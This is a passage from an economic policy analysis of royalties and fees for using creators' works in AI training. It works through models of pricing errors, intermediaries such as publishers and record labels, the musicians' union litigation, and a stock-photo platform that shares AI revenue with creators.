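Peukert's figures and formulas imply that setting the royalty ten percentage points too high would cost only about $0.15 billion a year, most of it overhead, while setting it ten points too low would cost about $7 billion. But he assumes nearly perfect competition among AI firms. If they could charge monopoly prices, the right royalty would be only about 5 per cent of their much larger sales, and setting it ten points too high would cost about $3.5 billion.

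His conclusion also depends on how much new works matter to AI. In the simulation, works that cost about $2.2 billion to restore are worth about $22 billion to AI users and firms, and any beyond the threshold are worth nothing to them. Paying too little therefore loses about ten dollars of value for every dollar saved. That ratio depends mostly on m, which measures how much freshness matters and which Peukert sets at 0.5 in his benchmark. If m were about 0.05, the works would be worth no more than they cost to restore, and below that the best royalty would be zero. Very expensive works also weaken the case, as the earlier calculation with costs ten times higher showed. Peukert adds that the range of acceptable rates narrows when administration is costly.

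The article market has no such asymmetry. A price of 50 and a floor of 70 each cause a loss of 100, and a floor of 80 does as much damage as the monopsonist's price of 40. The last few articles are worth barely more than they cost, and a developer that must pay a high price for each article buys fewer. Peukert's royalty on sales does not discourage use, so the harm from a high rate falls on AI users.

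The loss from a mistake also depends on the form of payment. If the authority sets the price per article 10 per cent too high or too low, 54 articles appear and the loss is 36. If it instead sets a pool for new articles, authors write about 63 when the pool is 10 per cent too large and about 57 when it is 10 per cent too small. The loss is about 9 in both cases, because each author receives less when more authors share the pool.

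An authority unsure of its figures would therefore do better to set a total pool of money than a price per work, provided that most of the pool goes to new works. If AI firms compete, Peukert's advice to round up suits local reporting, which models cannot replace. For stock photographs or general web text, where one more work may add almost nothing to a model, rounding up mostly takes money from AI users.

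## Who pays and who is paid

A fee goes to whoever holds the rights, which is often a publisher, a record label or a website, and a developer may recover part of it by charging its users more. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the payment reaches the author and comes out of the developer's profit.

### Rights that creators no longer hold

Authors usually license or transfer their rights to a publisher in return for an advance and royalties, while employees often never own what they make. TechnoLlama's *All watched over by llamas of loving grace* observes that many creators now work for large conglomerates that keep ownership of everything they produce. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid, and the Rights That Copyright Doesn’t Own* (2026) explains that film studios also own the copyrights, but directors' incomes depend on how the studios use them. Christopher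 Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America, wants studios to protect their films against unauthorised AI use.

In music, a court now has to consider who is owed a share of AI fees. Universal and Warner licensed recordings to the AI music generators Suno and Udio in autumn 2025, after litigation. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* campaign says the labels paid nothing to the musicians who played on the recordings. The union sued in June 2026, arguing that its collective agreement entitles musicians to payment for "new uses". According to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026), Universal wanted to settle the matter through negotiation and Warner was disappointed by the suit. Warner has since asked the court to dismiss it (Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit over AI deal*).

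The union also planned to resume talks on 3 November over a new agreement with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. It wants musicians to be paid for AI uses and to be able to refuse them (The Trichordist, *Human Made, Human Paid*, 2026). Payment for recordings already made would be a transfer, but better terms for future sessions could affect how many musicians stay in the profession.

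Websites acquire their rights through terms of use that members accept with a click. Jia and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that changing such terms to allow AI uses may be deceptive, but Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been changing theirs anyway. Even a site that wanted to share its fees might not know whom to pay. An analysis of more than 1,800 datasets found that over 70 per cent left out licence information, and that more than half of the licences it could check were wrong.

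### Whose human right is it?

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that stronger copyright may enrich publishers, labels and studios without raising creators' pay, though she agrees that creators should share in the value of AI. Rijo (2026) reports her argument in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. She posted her paper, "A Human Right to AI Remuneration?", on 16 October 2026, after the European Parliament's March resolution had described AI companies' use of copyrighted works as a violation of creators' fundamental rights.

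Izyumenko's argument rests on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in force since 1976, which protects people's moral and material interests in works they have authored. A publisher that has bought a copyright owns property but did not write the book, so a licensing system that pays only the publisher does not fulfil the author's right. Izyumenko and her colleague Martin Senftleben had already examined the similar problem of online streaming in *Author remuneration in the streaming age* (Senftleben and Izyumenko, 2025).

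She considers two remedies, a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to payment for each creator, and finds a weakness in each. The main risk of a levy is that the money supports the cultural sector without reaching the people whose works developers used. The Dutch Council for Culture, which advises ministers, recommended a levy in June 2026 on generative AI providers operating in the Netherlands. Gore-Langton (2026), in *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say*, reports that the proceeds would go to creators and the cultural sector through collecting societies. The societies' rules would determine how much an individual illustrator received.

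A payment right that creators cannot sign away is more direct. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger would replace the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment to authors for commercial training, according to infojustice, a website on intellectual property. But publishers can offset such a payment by lowering the advance in new contracts. Suppose a publisher expects 10 in training fees from a book, and a new law gives the author half. If she has already signed her contract, she gains 5. If she is still negotiating, the publisher can cut her advance by 5, leaving her no better off. The right therefore helps most with existing works and with authors whose advance is too small to cut.

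### A publisher between developer and author

Fees paid to a publisher may still reach authors. If several publishers want an author's next book, each has reason to raise its advance by the amount it expects to earn in training fees. If only one publisher wants the book, it can keep the fees.

Suppose an authority sets the correct fee of 60 per new article in the article market, developers pay it to the publishers who commission the articles, and publishers have no costs other than authors' pay. Competing publishers bid authors' pay up to 60, and authors write 60 articles. A single publisher that offers every author the same price is a monopsonist. Each article brings it 60 and its marginal outlay is 2Q, so it buys 30 articles at 30 each. The loss is 900, more than twice the loss the single developer caused, even though the developer now pays the correct fee.

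| Who receives the fee of 60 | Articles, and authors' pay for each | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, or publishers that compete for them | 60 at 60 | 0 |
| One publisher | 30 at 30 | 900 |
| One publisher, with half guaranteed to authors | 30 at 30 | 900 |
| One publisher, with three quarters guaranteed to authors | 45 at 45 | 225 |

A guaranteed share works like a price floor, so it has no effect unless it exceeds what the publisher would have paid without it. The danger is smaller than in the example for most writers, because they can approach more than one publisher and often negotiate individually. The example fits a website that holds all the rights in its field and offers everyone the same terms.

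Intermediaries keep very different shares. HarperCollins kept half of its $5,000 per title, Reddit kept everything, and the European collecting societies in Peukert's sample spent about a tenth on overhead. Some European schemes that pay for permitted uses also split the money equally between authors and producers. If a collecting society spent 10 per cent of a 3,600 pool on administration and gave half of the rest to producers who passed none of it on, authors would receive 1,620. That would pay for about 40 new articles, the same number as in the single-buyer case.

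### How much of a royalty users pay

How much of a royalty developers pass on to users depends on how strongly they compete with each other. Suppose an AI subscription costs 20 a month to provide. If developers compete fully, they charge 20. With a royalty of 20 per cent of sales revenue, they must charge 25 to have 20 left, so users pay the whole royalty.

Without the royalty, a single developer would charge 70, halfway between its cost of 20 and the price of 120 at which nobody subscribes. The royalty has the same effect on its price as raising its cost to 25, so it charges 72.5. It passes on only half of the increase because a higher price would lose it too many subscribers.

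| | Competing developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after the royalty | 20, then 25 | 70, then 72.5 |
| Royalty collected | 475 | 689 |
| Loss to users | 488 | 122 |
| Loss to developers | 0 | 695 |
| Value lost | 13 | 128 |

If n equal developers each decide how many subscriptions to sell while taking the others' sales as given, they pass on n/(n + 1) of a cost increase, which is two thirds for two developers and five sixths for five. These fractions depend on the straight-line demand in the example. If demand has a different shape, even a monopolist may raise its price by more than its cost rises.

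A royalty on a dominant developer comes mostly out of its profit, but it destroys more value than a royalty on competing developers. The dominant developer was already charging well above cost, so each subscriber who leaves valued the service at about 50 more than it cost to provide. Under competition, which Peukert's simulation approximates, that gap was at most 5.

The fee OpenAI pays News Corp does not rise when OpenAI gains a subscriber, so it gives OpenAI no reason to charge each subscriber more. Over time, competing developers would have to recover such fees from users or leave the market, while a developer with large profits could absorb them.

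### When a platform pays for training data

A company that sells both human work and AI output has a less obvious way to pass on the cost. Luo and colleagues model a stock-photo platform with two creators whose styles lie at opposite ends of a line. Customers are spread evenly along the line according to taste, and a creator's work is worth less to customers further from her end. The platform sets one price for both creators' works and another for AI output, which can match any customer's taste exactly if the platform has trained the AI on both creators' work.

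The table below applies their formulas and numerical example to 1,000 customers. At a perfect match, the stronger creator's work is worth 70 and the weaker creator's 40. Each work is worth 100 less to a customer at the opposite end of the line from its creator. AI output is worth 55 to every customer. Creators receive 30 per cent of the revenue from their own works, and staying on the platform costs the weaker creator about 516. Before the platform had AI, it charged 27.5 for either creator's work. The weaker creator had 125 customers, the stronger had 425, and 450 people bought nothing.

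The platform can now charge 55 for AI output, which is the most AI customers will pay. If it pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator must cover her 516 from sales. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' works at 35, where 49 people buy from her and her share of the revenue is just enough. At a higher price she would leave and take her data with her, making the AI worse and harder to steer towards tastes like hers.

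If the law makes the platform split 30 per cent of its AI revenue equally between the creators who contribute data, the weaker creator's half is about 7,600. That is far more than she needs to stay, so the platform raises the price of creators' works to 62.5. Nobody buys from her at that price, and most of the stronger creator's customers switch to AI as well.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
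|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' works | 35 | 62.5 |
| Price of AI output | 55 | 55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator, the stronger creator and the AI | 49, 349 and 602 | 0, 75 and 925 |
| Weaker creator's gain, after costs | 0 | 7,120 |
| Stronger creator's gain, after costs | 2,770 | 8,140 |
| Customers' gain | 6,210 | 280 |
| Platform's profit | 42,890 | 38,890 |
| Total surplus | 51,870 | 54,430 |

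Creators gain 12,490 between them. The platform makes the payment but loses only 4,000, while customers lose 5,930. The price of AI output does not change, so a regulator who checked only that price would miss the customers' loss. The platform would not pay voluntarily at these figures. It would do so only if the weaker creator's cost of staying were at least 82 per cent of the level at which she would have left before the platform had AI.

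### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. If the platform has a permanent right to old works, it loses less when the creators leave. It might then displace them whether or not the law requires payment, and the payment would be closer to a pure transfer.

With two creators, each one's departure badly damages the AI. Losing one contributor from a library of millions would hardly affect it, so the library's prices would protect contributors only if large numbers were likely to leave together. This protection also requires the platform to control the price of human work. On a site where illustrators set their own fees, the platform could not raise prices directly, though it could charge a higher commission.

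AI output must also be easy to produce. If the effort of describing the picture they wanted offset more than about 36 of the 55 that the result is worth to customers, the weaker creator would start selling again. Customers lose so much partly because the AI is worth the same to all of them, so its seller can capture their whole gain with one price. Competition from another good AI service would limit that price.

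The sharing rule matters less in the main case. Sharing AI revenue according to each creator's contribution to the AI's quality would move about 2,080 from the weaker creator to the stronger one without changing any price. But if the weaker creator's work added very little to the AI, her share might no longer cover her costs, while an equal split would still keep her on the platform.

### Transfer, waste and new work

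About four fifths of the creators' gain in this example is a transfer from customers and the platform. The other 2,560 or so is new value, because most of the customers who switch to AI get pictures that suit them better. The best outcome would be if the 150 customers closest to the stronger creator's style bought from her and everyone else used AI. Without payment for data, 398 people buy from creators and about 2,830 of value is lost, while with payment, 75 people buy from creators and the loss is about 280.

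These losses arise because customers get less suitable pictures, not because pictures go unmade. The model fixes the number of creators and the quality of their work, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment would keep new work coming. Payment might help by keeping the weaker creator in business, but an equal share gives her little reason to improve. If her work rose in value from 40 to 41, AI output would be worth 0.5 more to each of its 925 customers, or about 460 in total. Under equal sharing, she would receive about 90 of the extra AI revenue. Sharing by quality would raise that to about 150, only a third of the value she had added.
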